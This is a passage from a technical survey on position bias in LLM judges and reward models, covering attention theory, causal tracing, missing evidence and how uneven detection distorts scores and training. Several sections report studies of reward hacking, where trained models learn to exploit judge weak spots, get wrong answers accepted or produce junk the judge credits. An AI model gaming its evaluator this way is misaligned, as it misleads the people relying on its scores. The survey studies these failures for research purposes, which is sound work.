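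Neither defence supports a general rule that early errors matter more. Both depend on the passage's role in the text, so a judge that deducted more for every error near the top would often be wrong.

### Separating position from dependence

To find out whether a judge responds to an error's position or to how much of the text depends on it, an experimenter has to vary the two separately. The experimenter could write a report with nine short sections that make sense in any order, and put a wrong figure in one of them. In one version, nothing else uses the figure. In another, three sentences in the same section calculate further results from it, so they are wrong too. The experimenter then moves the whole section to the start, middle or end of the report, which doesn't change the number of dependent sentences or their distance from the error.

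The table gives invented deductions for three judges, using one point per wrong sentence as the standard.

| What affects the judge's deduction | Isolated error, start | Isolated error, end | Three dependent sentences, start | Three dependent sentences, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence only | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Position only | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

All three judges deduct more for an early error that has consequences (4, 2 and 5 points) than for a late error that has none (1 point), so this comparison doesn't show which of them respond to position. Most natural texts allow only this comparison. Isolated errors do show it, because only a judge that responds to position deducts different amounts for them at the start and end of a text.

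Each version needs a matched control in which the figure and everything calculated from it are correct. The section would then interrupt or frame the report equally in the version and its control. A control like this would have prevented the confusion over true and false statements in the reasoning-chain experiment. The prompt should also specify whether later work that correctly follows from a mistake earns credit. Otherwise, a judge could reasonably deduct either 1 point or 4 for the same error, depending on how it marks that later work.

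In a third version, the writer could notice the wrong figure and correct it. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) distinguishes between steps that build on an earlier mistake and steps that correct it or start afresh. A good judge would deduct little or nothing for a corrected mistake, wherever it occurred.

In a more realistic experiment, the experimenter would plant the error, let a model write the rest, and sort the results by whether the model used, corrected or ignored the wrong figure. But if models correct early errors more often than late ones, as Qwen2.5-7B seemed to, position and dependence would again be confounded, so the experimenter would have to compare positions within each group.

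The judge should also list the errors it finds before giving a score, so that the experimenter can distinguish errors the judge missed from errors it gave little weight.

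## Why would a judge give some parts of a text more weight?

Researchers have proposed several causes, but most of the evidence comes from language models in general rather than from judges. The design of most models gives the start and end of an input more influence than the middle even before training, and training can strengthen or offset this imbalance. A classifier reward model may also favour the end because it computes its score from the last token. Some apparent position effects could instead arise because the text doesn't contain the evidence that a sentence is wrong.

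### Why early tokens gain influence

A language model passes its input through many layers, often 30 or more. It keeps a list of numbers, called a representation, for each token, and each layer uses attention to update this representation with information from other tokens. In most of today's models, a rule called the causal mask limits each token to information from itself and earlier tokens. Without the mask, a model learning to predict the next token could copy it from the input.

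The mask gives early tokens more routes to the end of the input. The first token can influence the last one directly and also through every token in between, while a token near the end has few intermediaries. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, worked out what follows in a network where attention is the only operation that moves information between tokens. As the number of layers grows, the share of every token's context that comes from the first token approaches 100%, whatever the text says. After $t$ layers, the share that comes from the token at position $j$ (for $j > 1$) is at most

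$$C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon\bigr)^{t},$$

where $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. This limit shrinks faster for larger $j$, so it is tightest for the latest tokens. The proof relies on the fact that attention never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero, which keeps every route back to the first token open.

Four tokens are enough to see the effect. Suppose each token spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can see. After one layer, the last token's representation is an equal mixture of all four. In the second layer, it averages four representations that are already mixtures. The first token's representation still consists only of itself, the second token's is half first token, the third's is a third and the fourth's a quarter. The first token's share of the last representation is now

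$$\frac{1}{4}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{4}\right) \approx 52\%.$$

After a third layer it is 72%, and the last token accounts for less than 2% of its own representation.

### Why the end keeps its influence

In real models, the first token doesn't take over like this. Each layer has a residual connection, which adds the result of attention to a token's existing representation instead of replacing it, so the token keeps some of its own information. The table shows each token's share of the last token's representation if each layer in the example keeps half of the old representation.

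| Network | 1st token | 2nd token | 3rd token | 4th token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only, 2 layers | 52.1% | 27.1% | 14.6% | 6.3% |
| Attention only, 3 layers | 72.0% | 20.0% | 6.4% | 1.6% |
| Half kept, 2 layers | 25.5% | 19.3% | 16.1% | 39.1% |
| Half kept, 3 layers | 37.9% | 22.0% | 15.6% | 24.4% |

With the residual connection, influence across positions forms a lopsided U, with the third token lowest. The mask gives more influence to tokens near the start and the residual connection gives more to those near the end, so the tokens in between benefit least.

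Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, tested this account on ten open language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured how much a small change to each input token altered the model's prediction of the next token, and often found a U-shape. They then compared the measured profiles with predicted ones, defining the gap as the average distance, as a fraction of the input's length, that influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the gap averaged 0.62 for the attention-only theory and 0.09 for a version that used the actual strength of the residual connection in each layer. A fixed half-and-half mix, like the one in the table, averaged 0.60, because over dozens of layers it also concentrates influence on the first tokens.

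Position encodings, which tell a model the order of its tokens, can also favour nearby text. One simple kind lowers attention by a fixed penalty $m$ for each token of distance. In the attention-only network of Wu and colleagues, the most influential token then stands about

$$\frac{t}{e^{m}-1}$$

tokens back. With $m = 0.1$, that is about 300 tokens back in a network of 32 layers and 600 in one of 64, so extra layers shift influence towards the start again. The more common rotary encoding has a much weaker pull towards nearby text.

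In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) found the U-shape in a small, untrained Qwen2 model. Removing the rotary encoding barely changed the shape, so the encoding can't be its original source. The shape remained after training, when the most influential position had about 1,000 times the influence of the least influential one, up from about 100 times before training.

These ratios don't predict how accurately a model retrieves facts. The best recent language models retrieve facts from the middle of a text almost as well as from the ends, which would hardly be possible if a thousandfold difference in influence meant a similar difference in accuracy. One reason is that slightly changing a token is a poor substitute for adding a relevant fact, because a trained model can direct attention to a sentence that matches the question, wherever it is in the text. Chowdhury explicitly doesn't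 treat influence as a measure of retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to task performance for future work.

None of these experiments involved a judge. Most judges run on models of the same basic design, so they probably start with a similar imbalance. But the theory describes positions in the whole prompt, and the text under review is only part of it. A report's opening paragraph may begin several hundred tokens into the prompt if the instructions come first, and its conclusion isn't at the end of the prompt if they come last. The design alone also can't explain why GPT-4o was weakest in the middle when it compared responses but weakest towards the end when it looked for security flaws.

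### What training adds

Many documents put their most important content at the beginning or end. A news report opens with the main facts, and a research paper states its claims in the abstract and repeats them in the conclusion. A model trained on such texts could learn to rely more on openings and endings.

Wu and colleagues tested how training data affects small attention-only networks. Each network saw eight items, each followed by a label, then a ninth item from the same class as one of the eight, and had to give the matching label. When the match was equally likely to be anywhere, the trained networks favoured the start, and more strongly with more layers. Of the kinds of skewed training data they tried, only data in which the match was always first or last produced a U-shape.

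MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* presents this work as discovering the mechanism that makes models neglect the middle. It names training data as another cause, but doesn't mention that the U-shape appeared only with data that favoured both ends. The masking theorem by itself explains a preference for the start.

Two differences between the studies may explain why this seems to conflict with Chowdhury's U-shape in an untrained model. Wu and colleagues left residual connections, which preserve the influence of the end of the input, out of their main theory. They also measured whether the network gave the right label, while Chowdhury measured sensitivity to small changes, and a model can be sensitive to the last token without having learned to find answers near it.

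Huang and colleagues suspected that the Skywork classifier favoured the end because the inputs in each training pair differ only in the response. The formula for the training penalty shows how this could happen:

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}}),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is a function that turns the difference into a probability. Only the difference counts. Suppose, as a simplification, that the score is the sum of a contribution from the instruction, one from the first half of the response and one from the second half. The instruction's contribution is the same for both responses and cancels out. If the two responses also have the same first half, that cancels too, and the model learns only from the second half.

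The causal mask prevents a token's representation from depending on later tokens. So every token before the first word that differs between the two responses has the same representation in both inputs, and a shared opening can't help the model tell the responses apart.

This cancellation doesn't by itself teach the model to ignore early text, because training neither rewards nor penalizes a contribution that cancels. Two separately written responses also usually diverge within a few words, so most of their text differs. Training would teach the model to favor the end of a response only if the quality differences in the training pairs tended to come late, for example because weaker responses start well and then repeat themselves or break off. No one seems to have checked where the differences in Skywork's training pairs lie.

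### Reading the score from the last token

With a causal mask, the last token is the only one that can draw on the whole input, so classifier reward models normally compute their score from it. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, gives the formula for models such as Skywork:

$$r = w^{\top} h_{\text{last}} + b.$$

Here $h_{\text{last}}$ is the last token's representation after the final layer, $w$ is a list of learned weights, and $b$ is a constant. Information about a 6,000-word report can affect the score only through $h_{\text{last}}$, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in Skywork.

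This could favour the end, because late text is closer to the last token and position encodings may give it an advantage. The residual connection best preserves the last token's own content, but in the reward models that Zang describes, that token is an end-of-sequence marker. The marker is the same for every response, so its own content can't distinguish a good response from a bad one. A preference for the last paragraph would therefore have to come from the marker's attention to nearby text. Training may encourage this. In Chowdhury's trained model, the strong influence of the final token had spread over roughly the last 10% to 15% of the input.

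The last-token explanation is specific to judges, but the evidence for it is indirect. Zang's masking experiment fits it but could have other explanations. Safety filters are a partial counterexample, because they did best at the start of chatbots' replies even though most of them presumably also begin their verdict from the final position.

A generative judge also computes the first word of its verdict from the last token of the prompt. But if it writes its reasons before its score, it can draw on the text again with each new word, for example to comment first on the introduction and later on section six. A classifier has to collect everything in one pass. Prompting a generative judge to give its reasons first could therefore make it less dependent on the end of the text, but a judge that gives only a number doesn't have this advantage.

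### Attention sinks

Many language models direct most of their attention to the first token, even when it means nothing. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The first token is usually a marker that opens the input. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that it received almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

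The sink absorbs attention that isn't needed elsewhere, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model neglects the rest of the text. Attention has many parallel units, called heads, and a head often has nothing useful to do. Its weights must still add up to 100%, so it puts them on a token that contributes little. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. When the preceding token was an apostrophe, the head focused on it. Otherwise it attended to the opening marker, which had the least content to pass on. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) likewise found that the first token draws heavy attention although it passes on unusually little content.

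The sink may even keep the model's token representations from all becoming alike, which tends to happen when many layers repeatedly mix a long input. In one test, Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a text, for example "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through Gemma's other representations when they had removed the opening marker.

An attention sink doesn't explain why a judge would favour the first paragraph of a report. The sink is normally the first token of the prompt, which is the same in every prompt and carries no information about the report. The sink also doesn't explain how an attention head divides its remaining attention between the report's beginning, middle and end. The experiments on sinks used general language models, and a judge based on one of them probably has sinks too.

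### Why attention weight is weak evidence of use

Sinks also show why a map of attention weights doesn't reveal which passages a judge used. What a token adds through attention depends on its weight multiplied by the content it passes on. Take an invented head that gives the opening marker a weight of 0.80 and a false date a weight of 0.02. If the size of the content is 0.1 for the marker and 5 for the date, their contributions are

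$$0.80 \times 0.1 = 0.08 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.02 \times 5 = 0.10.$$

The date adds more with a fortieth of the attention.

By a model's middle layers, a token's representation contains information from many earlier tokens. If the last token attends strongly to the final sentence of a report, the information it receives may have originally come from the introduction.

Some methods use attention as a measure of contribution anyway. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) divides a reward among the words of a response according to the attention weights that the reward model used when it computed the score. This takes little extra computation because the model has already calculated the weights, and it may be good enough for training. But a large weight doesn't prove that a word caused the score. Nor do the late jumps in attention that Zang observed when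 a reward model chose the wrong reply prove that those jumps caused the error.

Better measures of contribution can also mislead. A reward model's score is exactly the sum of what each attention block and other processing block adds to the last token, so researchers can calculate each block's share. Nadaf did this for Skywork and another reward model, ArmoRM, on about 695 pairs of responses. He then swapped each block's activity between the better and the worse response and measured how much the score changed.

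The calculated shares were a poor guide to which blocks changed the score most. The rank correlation between a block's share and its effect on the score, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was −0.03 for ArmoRM and −0.26 for Skywork. Nadaf suggests that other blocks can make up for one that changes. The experiment compared parts of the model, not parts of the text, but it gives reason to be careful about inferring causes from a model's internal weights. Finding out whether a passage matters to a judge requires changing something and seeing whether the verdict changes.

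### Tracing an error through two judges

Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, made such changes inside two judges, Themis and Prometheus. Both are open 32-layer models trained to rate texts from 1 to 5. The researchers had GPT-4o insert one error into each summary of a news article, which gave them pairs of clean and corrupted summaries. They drew 200 pairs for each of eight error types, including misspellings, wrong tenses, swapped names and altered numbers.

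Their method, causal tracing, begins by running the judge on both versions. The experimenter then runs the corrupted version again, but at one layer and one token replaces the judge's internal state with the state from the clean run. If this restores the clean rating, information about the error was passing through that point. The measure is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}.$$

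If the clean summary gets a 4, the corrupted one a 3 and the patched run a 3.6, the effect is 0.6.

Information about the error followed a similar route in both judges. In roughly the first six layers, the effect was concentrated at the altered word. In the middle layers, attention carried the information to the final position of the prompt, mainly in layers 13 to 15 in Themis and over a wider range in Prometheus. Later layers turned it into a rating, which became readable around layer 26 in Themis and 25 in Prometheus. The depths were the same for a second collection of much shorter summaries.

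Replacing the state of an altered word in the first few layers is nearly the same as putting the original word back, so it would restore the rating whether or not the judge had recognised an error by then. The early stage is therefore less informative than the transfer to the final position, which depends on what the judge does with the word.

Vasava and Jiang repeated the experiment on Llama-3-8B, the general model from which Themis was made, and found the same transfer in the middle layers, so this route isn't unique to judges. Training as a judge mainly sharpened the division between the stages and made the rating emerge two layers earlier. This is some reason to expect that findings about language models in general apply to judges too.

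The study identifies a place where a judge could lose information about an error in a long text. The final position has to get that information from one word among thousands, and it might not if the middle of the input has less influence there. The study doesn't show that this happens. Its texts were short summaries, and Themis's prompt put the summary after the article and just before the request for a rating, so no error was far from the final position.

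The researchers also had to leave out pairs in which the rating hardly moved, because the formula would then divide by a number close to zero. In one analysis, only 25% to 40% of the pairs with language errors and 50% to 70% of those with factual errors remained. The study therefore describes how a judge processes errors that affect its rating, but provides little information about those it misses.

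An experimenter could study missed errors by placing the same error at different points in a long report and training a simple classifier to detect it from the judge's internal states, both at the faulty sentence and at the final position. If the error were always detectable at the faulty sentence, but detectable at the final position only when that sentence was near the beginning or end of the report, information about errors in the middle would not be reaching the final position. If the error were detectable in both places and the rating still didn't change, the judge would be giving it too little weight.

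### When the evidence isn't in the text

All these explanations assume that the judge could have caught the error if it had given the passage more weight, but often it couldn't. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house and answered that they didn't allow an estimate. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

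The researchers gave three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) 1,100 claims, with and without the documents that the claims were supposed to reflect. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 77.5% and 79.5% with the documents, but between 56.5% and 58.7% without them, which is not far above guessing. A stronger judge didn't make up for the missing evidence on a second collection, in which judges had to locate errors in longer answers. Claude Opus 4.8 had an F1 score of 0.217 without the source, while a mid-tier judge with the source scored 0.336.

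The benefit of seeing the source depended on where the evidence for an error was. Before looking at the scores, Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 categories of error by how much of the evidence lay outside the text under review. Seeing the source raised the detection rate by an average of 21 points for errors whose evidence was entirely outside the text. For errors visible in the text itself, the detection rate fell by 10 points, partly because of odd results for translations out of English.

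Some of these detection rates depend on how one matches a judge's complaints to the marked errors. With a lenient method, detection in one test rose from 65% to 91% when judges had the source. With a strict method that credited any complaint quoting the faulty words, detection was 95% without the source and 92% with it. The judges without the source quoted so much of the text that they hit most errors by accident. They flagged 73% to 80% of the text in answers with no errors, so missing evidence can lead to false alarms as well as missed errors. The results for the 1,100 claims don't involve matching.

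Missing evidence could easily pass for a middle deficit. An error in a report's introduction or conclusion often contradicts another passage, but a detail in the middle may appear only once, and the judge then needs an outside source to check it. Suppose a judge detects 70% of errors that contradict something else in the report and 30% of those that don't, regardless of position. If the first kind makes up three quarters of the errors at the ends but only a quarter of those in the middle, the detection rates are

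$$0.75 \times 70\% + 0.25 \times 30\% = 60\%$$

at the ends and 40% in the middle. The 20-point deficit has nothing to do with how the judge reads.

This could explain part of the results for financial documents, where each segment contained different errors. It doesn't explain the safety filter results well, since a request for help with a crime is recognisable without a source. It also doesn't explain why models missed security flaws late in a file, because the researchers moved the same block of code to different positions.

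The two kinds of explanation can also overlap. When judges checked summaries of long documents, giving them the document raised their balanced accuracy only from 68.9% to 70.0%. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the judge couldn't use a source that long. Yet in another test, placing the right source among as many as ten irrelevant documents lowered detection by only 2 to 5 points. If a judge doesn't use a source in its prompt, the result is the same as if the source were missing, so supplying the evidence doesn't rule out a position effect within the source.

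An experimenter could separate the causes by placing the same error at different positions in a report and running the judge on each version with and without a short note giving the correct fact. If the note removes the middle deficit, the judge had read the sentence but couldn't tell that it was wrong. If the deficit remains, the judge is probably failing to connect the sentence with the evidence or giving the error too little weight.

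## What does uneven sensitivity do to scores and to models trained on them?

If a judge detects errors better in some parts of a text than in others, equally flawed texts can get different scores. This distorts a ranking only when the writers being ranked make their errors in different places. In training, a model gains least from correcting errors where the judge is most likely to miss them. Its errors won't necessarily become more concentrated in those places, and nobody seems to have checked whether they do.

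### Equally flawed texts, different scores

Let $f(p)$ be the number of errors at position $p$ in a text, and $d(p)$ the judge's detection rate there. The expected number of errors that the judge catches is

$$\sum_p f(p)\,d(p).$$

Suppose a judge detects 80% of errors in the first third of a text, 50% in the middle third and 70% in the last. If a text has four errors, the judge catches an average of 3.2 when they are all in the first third and 2.0 when they are all in the middle. If it deducts one point from 10 for each error it catches, the average scores are 6.8 and 8.0. A text with six errors in the middle would average 7.0, still higher than the text with four in the first third.

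The result of a single comparison varies by chance. If the judge detects each error independently, the text with four errors in the middle scores higher 72% of the time, ties 19% and scores lower 9%. Averaging over many texts reduces this random variation but not the gap of 1.2 points.

The gap disappears if every writer spreads errors through the text in the same way. If the errors are spread evenly, this judge catches two thirds of each writer's errors, so all the scores are too high but the ranking is right on average. Working out how much a position effect distorts a ranking therefore requires knowing where errors occur in real texts.

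### Where errors occur in long outputs

Yang, Yoon and colleagues examined long summaries by four language models in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025). They broke each summary into single facts, scored how well the source document supported each fact, and averaged the scores for each fifth of the summary. For Llama 3.1-8B's summaries of 8,000-token Wikipedia texts, the averages from the first fifth to the last were 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61. Most of the models did worst near the end, but Mistral-7B often did worst at the start. Scores for human-written summaries of news articles dipped around the middle and then recovered, so the decline near the end isn't simply a feature of summaries.

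Subtracting each score from 1 gives a rough estimate of the share of facts that are wrong. By this estimate, the last fifth of Llama's summaries contains 26% of the errors, compared with 20% if errors were evenly spread. The table applies the formula to three hypothetical judges, each of which would catch 60% of evenly spread errors.

| Invented judge | Detection rate in each fifth | Share of Llama's errors caught |
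|---|---|---|
| Weak in the middle | 80%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 70% | 60% |
| Weak at the start | 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% | 62% |
| Weak at the end | 80%, 70%, 60%, 50%, 40% | 58% |

The judges' weak spots are very different, but the totals differ by only 4 points. The position effect would change the score a lot only if the errors were much more concentrated.

In GPT-4o's biographies, by contrast, most of the decline in accuracy comes right after the first sentence. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that 97.1% of the facts were correct in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second, and 90.8% across all sentences after the first.

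Zhao and colleagues also tested why longer answers are less accurate. The accuracy of later text barely changed when they put a false birth date in the first sentence or lengthened the section before the one they checked. Accuracy fell when the model had to write more on one topic. When it wrote 400 words on a person's early life or career alone, 86.0% of the facts were correct, compared with 88.3% when it split the 400 words between the two. They conclude that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. If so, errors in a report with many sections might cluster towards the end of each section.

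In research papers written by AI agents, the errors are much more concentrated. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026), in *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, gave agents a short overview of each of 51 published papers, along with its figures, tables and references, and had them write the full paper. A model then compared the claims in each section with the original paper, and an agent rechecked the contradictions the model found. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 made 10.4 serious errors per paper, of which 8.3 were in the methods and experiments sections and 1.0 in the abstract and introduction. For Codex with GPT-5.4, the figures were 3.0, 2.2 and 0.4.

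These are counts, so they don't show that the agents were less careful in the methods section, which may simply contain more claims that one can check. The formula needs counts, though. Suppose a judge detects 80% of errors in the abstract and introduction and 50% elsewhere. It would catch 5.5 of Claude Code's 10.4 errors (53%) and 1.6 of Codex's 3.0 (54%). Both agents' papers would look about half as flawed as they are, but the ranking would be right. (Miyai and colleagues didn't check the conclusions, so the real shares could be somewhat different.)

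### How accurate judges are on long texts

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents LongJudgeBench, which compares judges' verdicts with those of human experts. Its texts average about 9,250 tokens and include research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, long chains of reasoning and medical reviews. Accuracy is how often the judge and the experts agree on which of two texts is better or, for chains of reasoning, on whether the final answer is correct.

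The researchers tested seven models as judges, one of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They tested each one with no extra help, with a rubric, with a reference (such as a model answer or an expert's report), and with both. Qwen3-Max with a reference had the best result, 67.4%, and the average over all 32 combinations was 56.4%. The models included GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6 but none of the strongest available at the end of 2026.

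The table leaves out the creative writing, which has no references, so that the four settings are comparable. The last column also leaves out the chains of reasoning.

| Setting | Average accuracy | Without the chains of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No extra help | 52.6% | 52.2% |
| Rubric | 55.4% | 55.5% |
| Reference | 58.7% | 54.1% |
| Rubric and reference | 57.9% | 53.7% |

References seem to help most, but the gain comes mainly from the chains of reasoning, where the judge can compare the final answer with the correct one. On the other texts, rubrics help slightly more. The benchmark counts a tie as wrong whenever the experts preferred one text, so a judge with accuracy near 50% isn't necessarily guessing.

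One can't attribute these errors to position. The experts judged whole texts and didn't mark where the flaws were, so $f(p)$ is unknown, and no text has a second version with the same flaw in a different place. A judge could do badly for other reasons without having a middle deficit, or could have a large one and still rank every pair correctly if the texts had their flaws in similar places.

On the benchmark's creative writing, swapping the two texts produced contradictory verdicts in 11% of pairs for Kimi-K2.6 and 79% for GPT-4o-mini. Some prompts didn't fit in the context window, and some judges refused to grade texts about criminal law. Both counted as errors. Accuracy generally fell with length on three of the six datasets but not on the others.

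Some flaws are omissions, which have no position in the text. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a molecule whose orientation was uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens but spent only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation, and this omission was its main flaw. Qwen3-Max gave the answer 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

### The incentive to correct an error

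In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers, a judge or reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the reward falls by $c$ for each error the judge catches. Removing an error at position $p$ then raises the expected reward by

$$c \times d(p).$$

If the invented judge from the start of this section deducts one point for each error it detects, correcting an error raises the score by an average of 0.8 points in the first third, 0.5 in the middle and 0.7 in the last. The incentive to correct errors is therefore weakest in the middle third, where the judge is least likely to detect them.

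This assumes that the judge deducts the same amount for every error it catches, that correcting one error doesn't affect anything else the judge rewards, and that the judge's chance of catching an error doesn't depend on how many others there are. The last assumption fails for a judge that stops after listing seven errors, because correcting one error out of 21 wouldn't change the reward.

Detection rates may also change during training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters gave about as many wrong maths answers after training against a judge as before, but the share of wrong answers that the original judge accepted rose from 44% to 93%.

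Under the formula, moving an error from the first third to the middle raises the expected reward by 0.3 points, while correcting it raises the reward by 0.8. A model that can do either gains more by correcting the error, so the formula doesn't predict that errors will move to the middle.

The middle could still end up with a larger share of the errors. Suppose a text starts with four errors in each third, and training removes 40% of them in the first third, 25% in the middle and 35% in the last, in proportion to the detection rates. That leaves 2.4, 3.0 and 2.6 errors. The middle's share rises from 33% to 37.5%, although it has fewer errors than before and none have moved there from the other thirds.

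For the number of errors in the middle to rise, the model needs some reason to write more doubtful claims there. One possible reason is that judges reward coverage. If an extra claim earns $b$ for completeness and has a probability $q$ of being wrong, adding it pays when

$$b > q\,c\,d(p).$$

If $b$ is a fifth of $c$, a claim is worth adding at the start if its chance of being wrong is below 25%, and in the middle if that chance is below 40%. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found rewards of this kind in training on rubrics, which rewarded completeness more directly than it penalised factual drift.

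### Can a model learn where its judge is weak?

To exploit a weak spot, a model would have to learn a general rule such as "accuracy matters less in the middle". *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied which of a judge's mistakes models learn as general rules. Yue and Vance trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with an LLM judge providing the reward. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states. On questions outside the training set, the model trained on its verdicts then refused to name 98% of such capitals that it had known.

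By contrast, when a judge accepted a wrong answer, the model mostly learned that answer for that one question. Only 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. Preferences about the form of an answer did carry over. For example, a judge that favoured long answers led to longer answers on new questions in all eight runs.

A missed error in the middle of a report resembles both cases. It is a wrong statement that the judge accepted, which suggests that a model trained on the scores would learn only that statement. But a model can tell roughly how far into a report it is, so it could also learn that errors are accepted in the middle, as it would learn a feature of form. Yue and Vance tested only short answers, so they did not test which of these happens with reports.

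Models can learn other rules about position from a reward. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), many models trained on multiple-choice maths questions with a biased answer order later chose option A too often when the order was random. Favouring option A is a much simpler rule than one about where to be careful in a long text.

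A model can find a spot where the judge's detection rate is low only if it makes errors there. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a model against judges that sometimes accepted junk, such as a lone bracket, as a correct maths answer. They had first taught the model to produce several kinds of junk occasionally. In the 12 main runs where the model began to exploit a judge, it always started with the kind for which its own production rate multiplied by the judge's acceptance rate was highest. That kind had the highest acceptance rate in only six of those runs. For a long text, the corresponding quantity is $f(p)\,(1-d(p))$, the number of errors at $p$ that the judge misses.

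### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have trained a model against a judge of long texts and recorded where in its answers the remaining errors were. Training on long texts is common, though. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), for example, used rewards for length, writing quality and format. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a reward for factual accuracy, which cut the share of incorrect claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%. Those figures cover whole answers, so the improvement could have been even throughout or mostly in one part.

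The closest result comes from short reasoning problems. *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* (2024) trained models with a separate reward for each token and found that, after training, the first error in a solution tended to occur closer to the final answer. The paper attributes this to the models learning to correct their early errors.

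But the first error would also move later if training reduced errors equally at every step. For example, if training lowers the chance of an error at each step of a ten-step solution from 30% to 10%, the average position of the first error moves from step 3.0 to step 4.6 among solutions with at least one error.

To avoid this problem, an experimenter would have to measure the error rate at every position before and after training, not just the position of the first error. The experimenter would also need a second training run using a judge with the same average detection rate but equal sensitivity at every position. Without that comparison, a rise in the share of errors found in the middle could simply mean that errors there are harder for the model to correct.

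## What makes a judge check the whole text?

The remedy with the best evidence is to ask for a separate verdict on each small part of a text. In tests on translations and code, judges working this way reported more of the errors in long inputs. The method takes more computation, can produce more false alarms, and can miss problems that appear only when a reader compares distant parts. Researchers have also tried training models on longer inputs and changing how the models distribute attention. Nobody seems to have tested any of these remedies on a judge by placing the same error at different points in a text, so the evidence that they make detection more even across positions is indirect.

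### Splitting the text into chunks

A judge that reads a report in ten chunks has to return ten verdicts, so it can't stop after the introduction. Each chunk still has a middle that the judge could neglect, but position effects can be smaller in short texts, as they were for safety filters.

Splitting files into chunks clearly helped models find security flaws in code, but it helped much less with financial documents. He et al. compared split and unsplit financial documents on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, each with and without thinking, and on a DeepSeek model. They also varied whether a prompt asked for all 15 types of error or only one. The table gives their reported averages for prompts that included examples. Precision is the share of a model's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of errors that the model detects.

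| Text in each prompt | Error types in each prompt (as printed) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | All | 36.89% | 28.49% | 30.64% |
| Whole document | One | 15.83% | 36.71% | 21.12% |
| Chunk | All | 14.64% | 37.95% | 20.14% |
| Chunk | One | 32.24% | 29.43% | 28.88% |

Taken literally, chunking raises recall from 28.49% to 37.95% when the prompt asks for all error types, but cuts precision from 36.89% to 14.64%.

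The labels of the two chunk rows are probably swapped. He and colleagues conclude that whole documents work better than chunks and that asking for all types at once works better than asking for one. As printed, the chunk results contradict the second conclusion, and the results for one type at a time contradict the first. If the two labels are swapped, both conclusions hold for all five models. The swap would also explain the precision figures. In the whole-document rows, asking 15 separate questions leads to more reports, which raises recall and lowers precision. The row labelled "Chunk, All" has the same pattern.

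With the labels swapped, chunking raises recall by only 0.9 points and lowers precision by 4.7. The recall figures for individual models are consistent with a sample of 615 errors, which would make the gain about six errors per model. A gain that small could easily be due to chance.

This small average gain could be the net result of two larger, opposing effects. Chunking may help a model find errors within a paragraph but prevent it from finding contradictions between paragraphs. He and colleagues blame such contradictions for the weaker results with chunks, but they don't break the comparison down by error type.

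In one of their examples, a document gives a tax rate of 6% in one place and 8% in another. In a second, Article 10 of a contract forbids early termination and Article 11 allows it. A judge can catch these only if both passages are in the same prompt. If two contradictory passages stand at random places in a text cut into $n$ equal chunks, the chance that they share a chunk is only

$$\frac{1}{n}.$$

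With ten chunks, the judge never sees 90% of these contradictions. It could read the chunks two at a time, but ten chunks make 45 pairs and 20 chunks make 190. It takes less compute to extract every date, figure and definition into one list and have the judge look for conflicts there, but this misses other kinds of contradictions.

Reading the whole document doesn't guarantee that a model will find every inconsistency. In *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (2026), even the best models missed almost half of them. Models can still be useful, since 136 of GPT-5's 196 suggestions about 50 research papers were genuine inconsistencies that the papers' authors had missed. People also struggle when contradictory passages are far apart, according to psychological research cited in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026).

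False alarms add up across chunks. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of clean chunks, and does so independently, the chance that it flags a clean report of ten chunks is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

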